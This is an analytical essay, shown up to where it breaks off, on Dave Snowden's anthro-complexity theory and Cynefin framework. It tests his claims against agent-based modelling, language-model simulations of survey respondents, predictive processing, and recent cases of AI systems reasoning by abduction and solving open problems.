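# Dave Snowden's anthro-complexity and the difference between human and machine sensemaking

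## What is anthro-complexity?

Anthro-complexity is Dave Snowden's name for his theory of complexity in human systems and for the consulting practice that goes with it. Snowden is a management theorist best known for the Cynefin framework, a scheme decision-makers use to work out what kind of situation they are in. His theory starts from complexity science, the study of systems such as ant colonies and bird flocks in which order appears without anyone directing it. Snowden argues that people are a special case because they have intelligence, identity and intention, so a science built on ants and birds will be wrong about companies, hospitals and governments.

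Snowden's background is in physics and philosophy. He told David Bent in the podcast interview *Dave Snowden* that he was handling strategy for Data Sciences when IBM bought the company over a weekend. IBM then paid him to do interesting things, which at that time meant knowledge management, the effort to keep and share what an organisation's staff know. That work led to projects for DARPA, the US military's research agency, on detecting faint early signs of threats, both before and after the attacks of September 2001. Singapore's government later paid him to build a system for scanning the horizon for risks. His own company, long known as Cognitive Edge and now trading as the Cynefin Company, dates from 2005. The Cynefin framework is older, and reached its 27th year in October 2026, according to The Cynefin Company's *Making Sense of Complexity*.

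### Complex adaptive systems and the Cynefin domains

A complex adaptive system consists of many interacting agents that adjust to one another, so that nobody can deduce its overall pattern from the parts. Snowden summarizes it as many agents, rich short-term interactions and no knowledge of the whole. *The new dynamics of strategy*, a 2003 paper by Cynthia Kurtz and Snowden, gives the example of flocking birds, which a computer can imitate with three simple rules and no leader. In a later interview on The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, Snowden distinguished "complex" from "complicated" with an example from the philosopher Paul Cilliers. Mechanics can take apart and reassemble an aircraft, which is complicated, but nobody can do that with mayonnaise, which is complex.

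The Cynefin framework builds on this distinction. Cynefin is Welsh for something like habitat, but Kurtz and Snowden use it in its fuller sense of a place of many affiliations, whose influence on us we never fully know. The framework's domains, some of which Snowden has renamed over the years, are now clear, complicated, complex and chaotic, with a central state of confusion, or aporia.

In the clear domain, everyone can see how cause leads to effect. Snowden's example, in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 11*, is driving on the left in Britain. The driver senses the situation, categorises it and responds with the one right practice. A strange noise in a car engine belongs to the complicated domain. There is a right answer, but it takes a mechanic to find it, so the sequence becomes sense, analyse, respond. Experts may reach several acceptable answers, so Snowden wants doctors to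 have some latitude in how they treat a patient.

Kurtz and Snowden illustrated the complex domain with a group of West Point graduates who had to manage playtime at a kindergarten. The graduates set objectives and prepared backup plans, but the result was chaos. Experienced teachers allow some freedom at the start, then encourage the patterns of play they like and break up the ones they don't. The sequence in this domain is probe, sense, respond, because patterns make sense only in retrospect and may not repeat. Snowden's working test is that a situation is complex if the evidence supports conflicting ideas about what to do and nobody can settle the matter before the decision is due. He advises running a small, safe-to-fail experiment on each idea, all at the same time.

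A motorway pile-up in fog would count as chaotic. Someone has to stop the traffic before anyone asks who braked first, so acting comes before sensing and responding. An example of the centre is a disagreement between two parents whose teenager has stopped going to school. One wants stricter rules, the other wants a psychologist, and they can't agree on what kind of problem they have. Kurtz and Snowden observed that people in such disputes pull the problem towards the domain where they feel most powerful.

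None of the domains is better than the others, and Kurtz and Snowden warned readers not to conclude that everything is complex. Snowden also insists that order, complexity and chaos are separated by phase shifts, like those between ice, water and steam, rather than by gradual transitions.

### From the 2003 paper to the 2026 definition

Kurtz and Snowden questioned three assumptions that they found throughout management and policy. The assumption of order is that human affairs have discoverable causes, so past success yields a recipe for future success. The assumption of rational choice is that people choose whatever minimises pain or maximises pleasure, so a manager can steer them by adjusting the two. The assumption of intentional capability is that whatever a rival does or acquires is part of a plan, or, as Kurtz and Snowden put it, that every blink is a wink. They accepted that all three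 assumptions hold in some contexts, but objected that the available tools rely on them everywhere.

They then listed ways people differ from the agents in an agent-based model, a computer simulation where many simple agents follow rules. For example, a hospital might announce that nurses may not leave the ward until their replacements arrive. One of the nurses is also a parent and a union member. A programmer could represent her in one line of code: if the replacement is late, stay.

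Kurtz and Snowden would object that the nurse has several identities, so a modeller cannot be sure whether the right unit of analysis is the nurse, her family or the union branch. Predetermined rules don't bind her either. She and her colleagues can agree to cover for one another, making the ward more orderly than the rule did, or they can refuse to comply. She can also know about events beyond her ward, such as a strike over the same rule in another city, whereas a termite reacts to chemical traces close by. Kurtz and Snowden offered these points as fairly modest challenges to modellers. They wrote that these differences make human organisations "more difficult to simulate", and they used simulations themselves to explore possibilities.

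The name "anthro-complexity" came later. In a January 2021 post for The Cynefin Company, Snowden recalled arguing with a scientist from the Santa Fe Institute, the leading centre for complexity research, who believed that his models could, with enough funding, account for the whole of human experience. Snowden's slogan in reply was that humans are not termites or birds. He tried calling his subject "social complexity", but sociologists who built models adopted the term. "Cognitive complexity" left out the humanities. He settled on "anthro-complexity" because anthropology is the study of humans.

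In March 2026 the facilitator Chris Corrigan (2026), in *A new definition of anthro-complexity*, remarked that Snowden's work had lacked a proper definition and reproduced a provisional one that Snowden had just written. It says that human complex adaptive systems are part of the natural world but "irreducibly different from other natural systems" in ways that affect how we should understand them and intervene in them. Intelligence, identity and intention make these systems what they are, so a manager should not treat them as complications. People produce meaning by acting, telling stories and dealing with one another, and they cannot undo the history behind it. Snowden concludes that practitioners should ask what a system is doing now and which small interventions would open up other futures, rather than what the system ought to become. The hospital might try two or three versions of the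 handover rule on different wards and see what the nurses make of each.

### Intelligence, identity and intention

In an earlier post for Cognitive Edge, Snowden describes intelligence as the ability to abstract from experience, to reflect on it alone and together, and to alter the world to suit our purposes. He adds that ideas can be contagious. In the 2026 definition he goes further and places this reflective capacity in language, relationships and cultural practice rather than in any one person. Suppose the nurse, told that she must wait for her replacement, decides that the rule exists to hide a shortage of staff, and says so over coffee. By evening the whole ward is calling it "the staffing rule", and people now obey or resist their own interpretation of the rule rather than what the manager wrote. The programmer's one-line nurse has a condition and a response, but no view about why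 the rule exists.

Abduction is the inference from a surprising fact to a hypothesis that would explain it, such as the nurse's guess about the staff shortage. It is part of Snowden's account of intelligence, not a fourth item on the list. In a post for The Cynefin Company, he describes it as something humans evolved to do and that apparently no other creature does.

In a post for The Cynefin Company, Snowden argues that human beings "rarely have single agency". Their identities can change in an instant with the context, and each change alters what they perceive. At six o'clock, in uniform and beside a patient, the nurse sees a patient who might be left alone. Then the after-school club rings to say that it is closing, and she sees the distance to the car park. At a union meeting the next day, she sees the same rule as a precedent for unpaid overtime. Snowden claims that identity filters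 what she notices in the first place, so even if a modeller gave the simulated nurse three roles and a rule for switching between them, she would not be weighing the same facts in each role. He also points out that people can hold their identity steady, for example by putting on a uniform or joining a crew with fixed roles, and hospitals use these methods all the time.

In another post for Cognitive Edge, Snowden calls intention the most problematic of the three. Human intention is often vague, "more a sense of direction than a specific goal", and it changes with circumstances and is easy to compromise. The nurse wants to look after her patients properly and doesn't want the hospital to take her evenings for granted, but she has no specific target, and next week she may settle for less than she would accept today. People can also put intention into symbols that commit others. If she starts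 a petition headed "Home on time", colleagues who sign it commit to a shared direction. If the manager hears about the petition and softens the rule before anybody signs, an imagined future has changed the conditions in which everyone is acting. The simulated nurse, by contrast, responds only to the present state of the ward.

Snowden separates intention from intelligence because he thinks this capacity to direct and adjust is vital to understanding human systems, since people seek change as well as respond to it. The consultant Glenda Eoyang proposed adding imagination, and Snowden considered ideology, but he kept the list to three.

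### Degree or kind?

In the earlier post, Snowden concedes that intent "is not fully unique to humans" and that intelligence "again is not unique". He doesn't qualify identity in this way. Yet *A fascinating talk from Dave Snowden* quotes an older definition in which human societies are "radically different" from insects, birds and chemical reactions, and by 2026 the word is "irreducibly". If animals have some intelligence and some intent, it is not obvious what makes the difference irreducible.

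In complexity science, "irreducibly" usually means that nobody can deduce the whole from the parts. That is also true of a termite nest, so this meaning can't explain what separates us from termites. Snowden's own idea of a phase shift suggests a more promising reading. A little extra heat turns ice into water, which behaves as a different kind of thing. Human capacities might likewise differ from those of other animals by degree and still produce societies that differ in kind.

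Symbolic language is the obvious candidate for the threshold. According to the earlier post, people use symbols to bind others to an intention and build collective identities, and abstraction lets them reflect on experience together. The Cynefin community's wiki page *Anthro-complexity* quotes Snowden as calling symbolic language "a critical aspect of that difference" in 2015. This seems to me the strongest version of the theory, although it attributes to language most of what the definition attributes to the three I's, and it leaves open how the theory applies to machines that also handle language.

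However, the 2026 text contains no argument for any threshold. It also describes the difference as one that matters for understanding and intervening, and a large difference of degree would matter in that way. "Irreducibly" is therefore too strong a word for the case Snowden has made so far.

### Natural science as a limit

Snowden's wider approach is called naturalising sense-making. He uses "sensemaking" to mean making sense of the world well enough to act in it. *Naturalising sense-making*, another page of the wiki, identifies the use of natural science as a constraint as the school's distinguishing feature. In Cognitive Edge's *science as a counter factual*, he explains that natural science establishes what is not possible for people, and that social theory, philosophy and the arts can then work within those limits.

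Snowden's favourite example is an experiment in which radiologists looked for anomalies in a batch of X-rays. The last X-ray contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of a cancer nodule, and 83% of the radiologists did not see it, even though their eyes passed over it. Snowden concludes that training people to notice the unexpected is futile. He would instead put a problem to the whole workforce at once and look for the 17% who see what everyone else has missed. The experiment is good evidence that experts overlook things, but it doesn't show whether a survey of the workforce would pick out the right 17%.

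Snowden dislikes the opposite method, which is to study successful organisations and generalise from what they have in common. In a post for The Cynefin Company, he uses Jim Collins's bestseller *Good to Great* as an example. He calls the research well conducted, but says that the chosen companies were mostly first into their fields, which is a simpler explanation of how long they lasted. He told Bent that such studies select only the positive cases, and that cases from before Covid are a poor guide to what to do after it. Kurtz and Snowden also tell stories, such as the one about the kindergarten. Snowden defends this in Cognitive Edge's *but is it scientific* (2016) by saying that Cynefin came from theory, which he then applied and modified in practice, while case-study researchers get their theory from the cases.

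Mike Jackson, a systems theorist at the University of Hull, doubts that this can work. In a passage quoted in Snowden's 2021 reply for The Cynefin Company, Jackson argues that it is difficult to remain scientific while accounting for identities, values and intentions, which social scientists have interpreted in many conflicting ways. Snowden answers that he has never confined himself to natural science, and that social science without such a constraint can assert more or less anything. After a later lecture at Hull, he conceded in another post for The Cynefin Company that science helps an investigator decide where to start and what to pay attention to, but does not give conventional scientific insight into a social system as a whole, because people can explain emergent patterns only after the event.

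This makes the theory hard to test. If the hospital treats its handover problem as complex, tries several versions of the rule and fails with all of them, a defender can say that the managers misjudged the domain. If one version succeeds, the explanation will look logical in hindsight, as Kurtz and Snowden say of any pattern that has settled. Tetradian's *Is Cynefin a cult?* (2009) argues that the sense people derive from the framework can be tested only in the framework's own terms.

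In 2016 Snowden held that work of this sort can be coherent with science without claiming to be pure science, and that it becomes pseudo-science only if someone claims it is pure science without allowing for error or replication. That is reasonable, but it protects Cynefin by holding it to a lower standard. Kurtz and Snowden did set their own standard when they wrote that the framework's value lies less in empirical verification than in its effect on its users' sensemaking and decisions. Researchers could measure that effect. Independent judges would first sort a set of real problems into domains. Teams trained in Cynefin and teams trained in something else would then work on the problems, and assessors who did not know which team was which would score the results.

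Such a trial would not settle whether people differ from termites in the way Snowden says. His position on that question is more open to refutation. He calls it "a fundamental error" to think that modellers will in time capture everything of significance about human behaviour, so a model that did would prove him wrong, although the two sides could argue for a long time about whether it had captured "everything of significance".

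## Why does Snowden reject computational accounts of people?

Snowden attacks two projects under the name "computational". One simulates a society with many software agents, and the other treats a mind as a device that takes in information and works out what to do. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Dave Snowden and Systems Thinking*, he grouped agent-based models, simulation and AI together as tools that tempt people who have not grasped how interconnected human systems are. His arguments against the two projects need separate tests, because an economist can simulate a fish market without any view about how brains work, and someone who thinks the brain is a computer may also think that nobody can forecast an election.

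### Three rules for a flock

Snowden usually has in mind Boids, a computer model that the programmer Craig Reynolds published in 1987. Each simulated bird, or boid, has a position and a velocity and responds only to neighbours within a short distance. At each time step, the computer calculates three small pushes. Separation pushes the boid away from neighbours that are too close. Alignment adjusts its heading and speed towards its neighbours' average, and cohesion pulls it towards their average position. The computer multiplies each push by a weight that the programmer has chosen, adds the results to the boid's velocity and moves the boid.

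When a programmer scatters a hundred boids at random, small clusters soon form, each with a shared heading. Clusters that drift within sight of one another merge. If the programmer then nudges a boid at the edge leftward, the average heading around it changes, so its neighbours turn slightly, then their neighbours, until the turn has spread through the whole flock. This happens even though the program contains no instructions for the flock as a whole.

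This depends on every boid following the same rules and seeing only what is nearby. Kurtz and Snowden observed that many natural patterns rely on signals that spread only locally. Neither condition holds for the nurse in the previous section, who hears of distant events, reinterprets rules and acts on what she imagines might happen.

Kurtz and Snowden criticised three ways of modelling people who belong to several groups at once. A modeller can give individuals social norms, but identity affects what people perceive as well as how they react. Treating the whole group as one agent hides the disagreements inside it. Tracking the spread of ideas instead of people does not capture someone who holds several identities at the same time. They also listed behaviour they thought would be hard to simulate with rules, including rumour, self-deception and messages whose meaning changes after they are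 sent.

In Cognitive Edge's *three or five*, Snowden makes a simpler complaint, that people don't make decisions as consistently as termites do. Inconsistency alone is not much of an obstacle to modelling, because a modeller can give each nurse a 70% chance of staying late and the predicted total for the ward may still be about right. People are harder to model when their options change, as when somebody starts a petition that the modeller never thought of.

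### Gell-Mann's remark

Snowden likes to cite Murray Gell-Mann, who won the Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on elementary particles, in support of his claim that nobody can model a human system. In a post for The Cynefin Company, Snowden recalls agreeing to explain this claim at a European complexity conference, then discovering that his audience consisted of people who modelled human systems. Gell-Mann, the other keynote speaker, supported him by repeating his own view that the only valid model of a human system is the system itself.

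That is a weak argument, because every model leaves things out. By this standard no weather model would be valid either, yet forecasters predict the next day's rain quite well. A more defensible reading is that some systems allow no short cut, so we can find out exactly what they will do only by waiting. That would rule out detailed forecasts but not useful statistics. Rutt made this point to Snowden, saying that he would never treat a single run of a simulation as a forecast, but that the spread of results over many runs can show whether extreme events are negligible or dominant, and that managers should prepare differently for each.

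Snowden largely accepted this. He told Rutt that agent-based models can illuminate aspects of a human system, but objected to people who treat them as predictions. The Cynefin community's wiki page *Anthro-complexity* goes further, calling agent-based modelling and Snowden's approach complementary. In HappySignals' *IT Complexity, Change, and AI*, a write-up of an interview, he says that nobody can model a complex system, but that one can "stimulate or simulate" it until patterns appear, and then begin to predict. Most people would call a simulation a model, so he seems to object to people who trust a fixed picture of causes, not to modelling in general.

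### Agents made from interviews

Kurtz and Snowden wrote about agents with hand-written rules. Researchers can now replace the rules with a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text, and prompt it to respond as a particular person would. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) describes this as a new kind of agent-based modelling. A model responding as a nurse can also write as a parent and a union member in the same paragraph, and its response to a notice can express suspicion about the motives behind it. Researchers can measure whether the real nurse would suspect the same things.

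The usual starting point is the work of Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, about their lives and their opinions. A language model then read each transcript and answered questions in that person's place. The 2024 version reported that these agents matched people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. A 2026 revision, which uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for its main simulations, gives the raw figures:

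| Source of the answer | Share matching the person's first answer |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Model with demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Model with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model, also trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

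Given only details such as age, race and politics, the model predicted people's answers barely better than guessing the most common answer for everyone. Adding the interview and survey answers closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of that guess and the consistency of people's own answers. Anyone who thinks identity is too fluid for a machine to capture has to explain this result.

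The same participants also played economic games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. The interviews and surveys did not help predict their choices. The average error was 0.29 with the interviews and surveys and 0.27 with demographic facts alone, compared with 0.21 for people repeating their own choices. The simulated people also behaved more like textbook rational actors than the real ones did. Kurtz and Snowden had complained in 2003 that management assumed people choose rationally, and the same assumption reappeared in the language models' output although nobody had programmed it in.

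Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They gave a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared this "digital twin" with the person in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share misinformation. The average correlation between twin and person was about 0.20, where 1 would mean the twins captured the differences between people perfectly. For twins given only demographic facts, it was 0.145. On a measure of closeness from 0 to 1, the full twins scored 0.748, the demographic twins 0.746 and random answers 0.629. A whole population of twins estimated the average human response about as well as a sample of ten people would.

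The two results conflict less than they seem to. Park's interviews and much of the survey covered politics, family and religion, although the team removed questions that overlapped too closely. Peng's team asked about situations that the twins' source material didn't cover. Real nurses facing a new rule are in a situation more like those in Peng's test.

Two papers from 2026 support the same conclusion. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* tested whether models could fill in a personality questionnaire as a given individual would, and found that they often kept their average error low by staying close to typical scores. GPT-4 did best, but only for some traits. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* predicts the distribution of a population's answers without using interviews. On questions withheld from the system, its error was 12% lower than that of a statistical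 model using demographics, although the questions came from survey families included in its training data.

So far, the tests support Snowden on particular people in unfamiliar situations, but count against him on whether a model can capture anything of who they are. They don't test his claim about societies, because each agent answered alone and couldn't rename a rule by talking with others. To test that claim properly, researchers would need to build agents for everyone on the ward, let them talk to one another for a simulated month, and compare the result with what the real staff did. They should also ask an experienced ward manager to predict the result, since a simulation that can't beat the manager's guess isn't worth much.

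People are also hard to predict because they respond to imagined futures. If the hospital publishes a forecast that the nurses will comply, they may refuse because of it. The economist Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that if people's reactions change smoothly with the number they read, there is a forecast that remains true after publication. But finding it requires knowing how people will react, which Snowden doubts anyone can know.

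### Minds that skip most of the data

Snowden's objection to computational accounts of people began as a criticism of managers. In an early post for The Cynefin Company, he rejected the belief that if the right information reaches the right place at the right time, attention and action will follow. He wanted computers to handle the volume of information and people to supply the meaning. He went much further in a talk described in UX Magazine's *chaos derrida and pigeons things i learnt from dave snowden*. According to the listener's notes, he told the audience to abandon all computer metaphors for human behaviour.

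Snowden gives his alternative in the Amplifying Cognition podcast interview *Dave Snowden on abductive reasoning, estuarine mapping, AI and human capability* (2023). He says people scan less than 5% of the data before they decide and fill in the rest from experience and imagination. They notice anomalies, so nobody thinks about walking until they stumble. This saves energy, as well as time in dangerous situations, such as when a lion is coming. People also store much of what they know in the stories of those around them, so they make decisions poorly alone but well in extended families and clans. The 5% figure is hard to assess because Snowden doesn't say what it is 5% of, but the general picture is familiar in psychology.

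Snowden's favourite evidence is the gorilla experiment from the previous section, but his account needs some correction. Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe, who published the study in 2013, used CT scans, which radiologists scroll through slice by slice, not X-rays. Twenty of the 24 radiologists (83%) missed the gorilla, although 12 of those 20 looked straight at it. Snowden's 17% were therefore four people. Drew and colleagues also tested 25 people with no medical training, and none of them saw the gorilla. The groups were so small that the difference between four and none could be chance, but the result still counts somewhat against Snowden's plan to consult the whole workforce.

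The experiment also doesn't count against the view that the mind is an information processor. A machine with limited capacity that had tuned itself to small white nodules would discard gorillas too. The study refutes the idea that people register whatever is in front of them, as a camera does. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that every intelligent system has blind spots and that odd errors alone do not show a lack of general intelligence. Snowden makes this allowance for radiologists, whose blindness he regards as efficient, but he told Rutt that changing the rules would be enough to defeat Google's Go-playing program.

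### Prediction as computation

Snowden credits the philosopher Andy Clark and the neuroscientist Anil Seth, among others, with showing how much saving energy mattered in human evolution. Both defend predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly guesses what its senses will report and corrects itself when the guess is wrong. In its simplest form the correction is a line of arithmetic:

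new estimate = old estimate + weight × (signal − prediction)

A nurse half-listening to a heart monitor, for example, might expect a beep every second. While the beeps arrive on time, the difference between signal and prediction is close to zero and there is nothing to correct. When a beep is missing, the difference is large and she looks up. The weight represents how much she trusts the signal, so it will be small if she knows the monitor has a loose lead.

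This theory explains most of what Snowden wants to explain, including why people neglect routine data and are sensitive to anomalies. It also describes a computation, and engineers use a version of it to track aircraft. MindBlog places Clark and Seth in a tradition, going back to Hermann von Helmholtz in the 1860s, that treats the brain as an inference engine. Preposterous Universe's *Karl Friston on Brains, Predictions, and Free Energy* presents the neuroscientist's related theory as an account of how the brain can update its beliefs quickly when the exact calculation would be too hard. *Five Fristonian Formulae* (Parr, Pezzulo and colleagues, 2025) is a tribute to Friston organised around five equations.

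Snowden could fairly reply that equations also describe a planet's orbit, though the planet isn't computing anything. Seth himself doubts that computation is enough for consciousness. One can therefore accept predictive processing while denying that the brain is a computer. But the theory isn't evidence against the brain being a computer, so Snowden can't use it to argue for abandoning computer metaphors.

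He also told Rutt that humans are analogue rather than digital, and he has returned to the theme since. Corrigan (2026), in *Groups, brains, and the fallacy of digital thinking*, quotes a September 2026 post in which Snowden calls the mix of cognitive profiles in an organisation "an analogue substrate to maintain". The distinction doesn't work as an argument against computation, because engineers built analogue computers long before digital ones.

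The energy argument is a little stronger, at least with the right numbers. According to the HappySignals write-up, Snowden thinks the brain runs on four megawatts. It actually runs on about 20 watts, so his figure is 200,000 times too high, and the correct one helps his case. At that rate, a brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours from birth to the age of 20, roughly what a European household uses in a year. The same write-up has him calling large language models the biggest contributor to global warming, which is badly wrong. The International Energy Agency estimated that all data centres together used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024.

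The brain is remarkably energy-efficient, which is a good reason not to waste brains, but this doesn't show that they work on a different principle from computers. A phone can do the same calculations as a 1940s computer on a tiny fraction of the power, and both are computing.

### Meaning between people

Snowden's definition of anthro-complexity causes him a different problem. The version Corrigan reproduced locates reflection and meaning between people rather than inside them, so it is not obvious why a machine that joins the conversation should have no part in that reflection and meaning.

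Rupert Wegerif, a professor of education at Cambridge, has made a similar argument about AI in general. Critics accuse Wegerif of projecting human qualities onto a tool, and he replies that they have misunderstood people more than AI. David Gurteen discusses this in the Gurteen Knowledge Letter (2026), in the same issue that recommends Snowden's views on AI. Gurteen suggests that the critics assume understanding exists within individuals. If it often arises between people, talking with a machine need not be a category error.

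Suppose the nurse asks a chatbot why a hospital would stop staff from leaving, and it suggests a staff shortage. She repeats this over coffee, and by evening the ward is calling it the "staffing rule". The chatbot has affected what the rule means there, much as a colleague's remark would have. Snowden could answer that the nurses made the meaning by taking up the suggestion, but they would have had to take up the colleague's remark too. He could also say, correctly, that a dictionary or an old memo can affect a conversation without understanding it. So Wegerif's argument shows that the machine can be part of the conversation, but not that it understands anything.

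A better answer in the definition is that people make meaning through embodied experience and a history they cannot undo. The nurse, unlike the chatbot, has a child waiting at the after-school club. That difference is real, but it comes from having a body and something to lose, and Snowden would need a further argument to show that no computer could have either.

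## Can machines reason by abduction?

Snowden's best-known argument about machines is that they cannot reason by abduction, as people can. The nurse reasons this way when she guesses that the new rule hides a staff shortage. If Snowden is right, a machine could process any amount of information about a hospital and never make that guess.

### Beans, metaphors and music

In a January 2024 post for The Cynefin Company, Snowden explains abduction using the example of a bag of beans. He takes it from Erik Larson, a computer scientist who argued in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that nobody has any idea how to program abduction. The example goes back to Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher who coined the term "abduction".

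If all the beans in a bag are white, we can deduce that any handful taken from it is white. If we don't know what is in the bag but take out a handful of white beans, we can infer by induction that the rest are probably white too. If we find white beans on a table next to a bag of white beans, we can infer by abduction that they probably came from the bag, because that would explain how they got there. This guess could easily be wrong. Peirce distinguished induction, which generalises what we have observed, from abduction, which introduces "something of a different kind from what we have observed" (quoted in Ketokivi, 2024, *Abductive Reasoning in Organizational Research*).

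Surprise often triggers abduction. Snowden paraphrases Peirce's pattern, which fits the nurse well. The hospital has always let staff leave on time and now forbids it, which surprises her. If the hospital were short of staff, the rule would not be surprising, so she suspects a shortage. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected in 1958 that this pattern can't explain where new ideas come from, because the hypothesis, here a staff shortage, is already in the premises. The pattern shows why the nurse's idea deserves attention, but she must have thought of it beforehand.

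Snowden adds two other accounts and considers all three compatible. One, from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson and his daughter Nora, centres on metaphor. According to *Abduction*, a page of the Cynefin community's wiki, Gregory Bateson defined abduction as "a double or multiple description of some object or event or sequence". Describing one thing in terms of another can reveal what a single description would not. Snowden told Amplifying Cognition that he was studying how animals and indigenous people look for food when they don't know where it is, because the comparison gave him new ideas.

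The other account is Snowden's own and concerns abstraction. He argues that art and music developed as far as Caravaggio and Wagner because they take us away from the material in front of us and let us connect things that seem unrelated. He links this to exaptation, or radical repurposing, as when feathers that had kept dinosaurs warm helped birds fly. In another post for The Cynefin Company, he says he and Nora Bateson hold similar views, but he wants abduction to work at scale and without a facilitator, which is one purpose of his SenseMaker software.

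Snowden admits that the same talent makes people prone to conspiracy theories. It also creates what he calls the problem of abduction, which he encountered while working for DARPA. When several people have different hunches, nobody knows which is right.

The three accounts may be compatible, but they describe different achievements, since a hypothesis can be false while a metaphor can only be more or less useful. Any chatbot will compare a hospital to an estuary if asked, so the claim that machines can't think abductively is interesting only if it means they can't produce good hypotheses or comparisons. Science is a reasonable place to look for good ones, since Snowden calls abduction rigorous and agrees with Peirce that it is the foundation of science (in a 2025 remark reproduced in Psybertron's *Cynefin 2025*).

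### The beans with numbers

Part of abduction is ordinary arithmetic. Suppose one of ten large bags holds only white beans, and in each of the others 10% of the beans are white. Somebody picks a bag at random and draws three beans from it, all white. Which bag did they come from?

Before anyone looks at the beans, the all-white bag has a 10% chance. It would produce three white beans every time, while one of the other bags would do so with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one time in a thousand. Bayes' rule combines these figures:

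probability of the all-white bag = (0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.001) ≈ 0.991

One white bean would have raised the chance of the all-white bag from 10% to 53%, and two would have raised it to 92%. The three drawn raise it to 99%. The result depends heavily on the alternatives. If the other nine bags had been 90% white, the same three beans would have raised the chance to only 13%.

A computer can do this easily, but somebody has to give it the list of bags. If a child had tipped the beans out of a toy lorry, the calculation would still divide 100% of the probability among the ten bags, because the lorry isn't on the list. A programmer could have the computer add to the list by combining ideas at random, but nearly all the additions would be useless. So the dispute with Snowden is about producing hypotheses that are worth checking. The philosopher Gilbert Harman's 1965 phrase "inference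 to the best explanation" fits the choice among candidates, whereas Peirce came to think of abduction as the only way to introduce a new idea.

### Insight without training data

Snowden argues that AI is "inductive almost by definition" because machine learning generalises from training data. People, he says, are capable of "insight without training datasets" because they aren't making forecasts from what has happened before. He infers that machines will miss whatever is really new. He writes that algorithms have not managed insight without training data so far and, following Larson, that they may never do so. He therefore refuses to use the term "artificial intelligence" and writes of "algorithmic insights" instead.

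The philosopher of science Wolfgang Pietsch supports the claim about machine learning. He argues that language models infer general relationships from a huge number of cases, with no prior hypotheses about language. He calls this variational induction: learning what makes a difference by comparing cases in which some circumstances change and others stay the same. This is why the models need text from as many contexts as possible.

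But "almost by definition" is a problem for Snowden. If whatever a trained system produces counts as induction because of how it learned, he is only telling us how he uses the word, and no discovery, however original, could count against him. If he means that training by induction limits a system to inductive conclusions, he is wrong, because language models also carry out deductions. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results on open mathematical problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of them came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Such a proof is entirely deductive. If a system trained on examples can deduce, Snowden needs a separate reason why it can't also abduce.

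His claim about people is just as doubtful, because the insight in his own examples depends on years of learning. In the same post he says that London taxi drivers get their intuition from spending two years or more riding around the city on a scooter with a map, learning the streets, until the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, has grown. He quotes his late colleague Larry Prusak, who said that intuition is "compressed experience". He also tells the old story of a retired engineer who fixes a machine with one tap of a hammer and bills £3,000, £20 for the tap and the rest for knowing where to hit.

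Snowden could reply that nobody assembled a data set for the engineer, who learned through his hands, from colleagues and from far fewer examples than a language model needs. That is true, and people are much more efficient learners. A child learns to speak from a tiny fraction of the text used to train a large model. But people's ideas still depend on what they have learned.

### A joke phrase and a clock

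A case from October 2026 comes close to a direct test. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that websites and software still use to prove they are genuine. The National Security Agency had supplied the numbers used to generate them, called seeds, without saying where the seeds came from, and some people suspected the curves had a hidden weakness. Each seed looked like a random string of 40 digits and letters.

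Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts the best explanation anyone had for the seeds, which was that Jerry Solinas of the agency had supposedly put a joke, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", through a standard scrambling formula. Amateur investigators looked for the phrase, and the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda announced a bounty for it in 2023. Then an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude, the company's AI model. *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the employee did not mention the joke. In under half an hour, Claude found that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that somebody had started with the time of day, and not from a joke.

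Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, explains the procedure and wrote his own program to check it. Computers store the time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970. Given a particular second, this generator always produces the same stream of numbers. The agency's program cut the stream into 20-byte pieces and tried each as a seed until it found a valid curve. If the generator starts at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, piece number 1,842 is the published seed of the curve P-256. The procedure yields about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and Valsorda has found no good reason why half are missing.

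This fits Peirce's pattern, because the numbers were puzzling and a generator started from the clock would make them a matter of course. Claude had very probably seen the story about the joke in training, since it had been on the web for years, yet it came up with a different explanation. That counts against a common view of language models. *Mean Articulation Machines*, a paper in *Strategy Science*, holds that they are sensitive to how often things occur in their training data and that human thinking remains indispensable for some strategic tasks. The people who went wrong had relied on a colleague's recollection, the kind of shared story that Snowden usually treats as a human strength.

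He could object that programmers have seeded random number generators from the clock for decades, so Claude only applied a familiar idea to a new case. That is correct, but the nurse did the same, since staff shortages are a known problem in hospitals. If abduction requires a kind of explanation that nobody has used before, people rarely reason by abduction either.

### Problems with answers

There are many more cases in mathematics. djbinder (2026) reports in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AI systems, or people with heavy AI help, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous of them.

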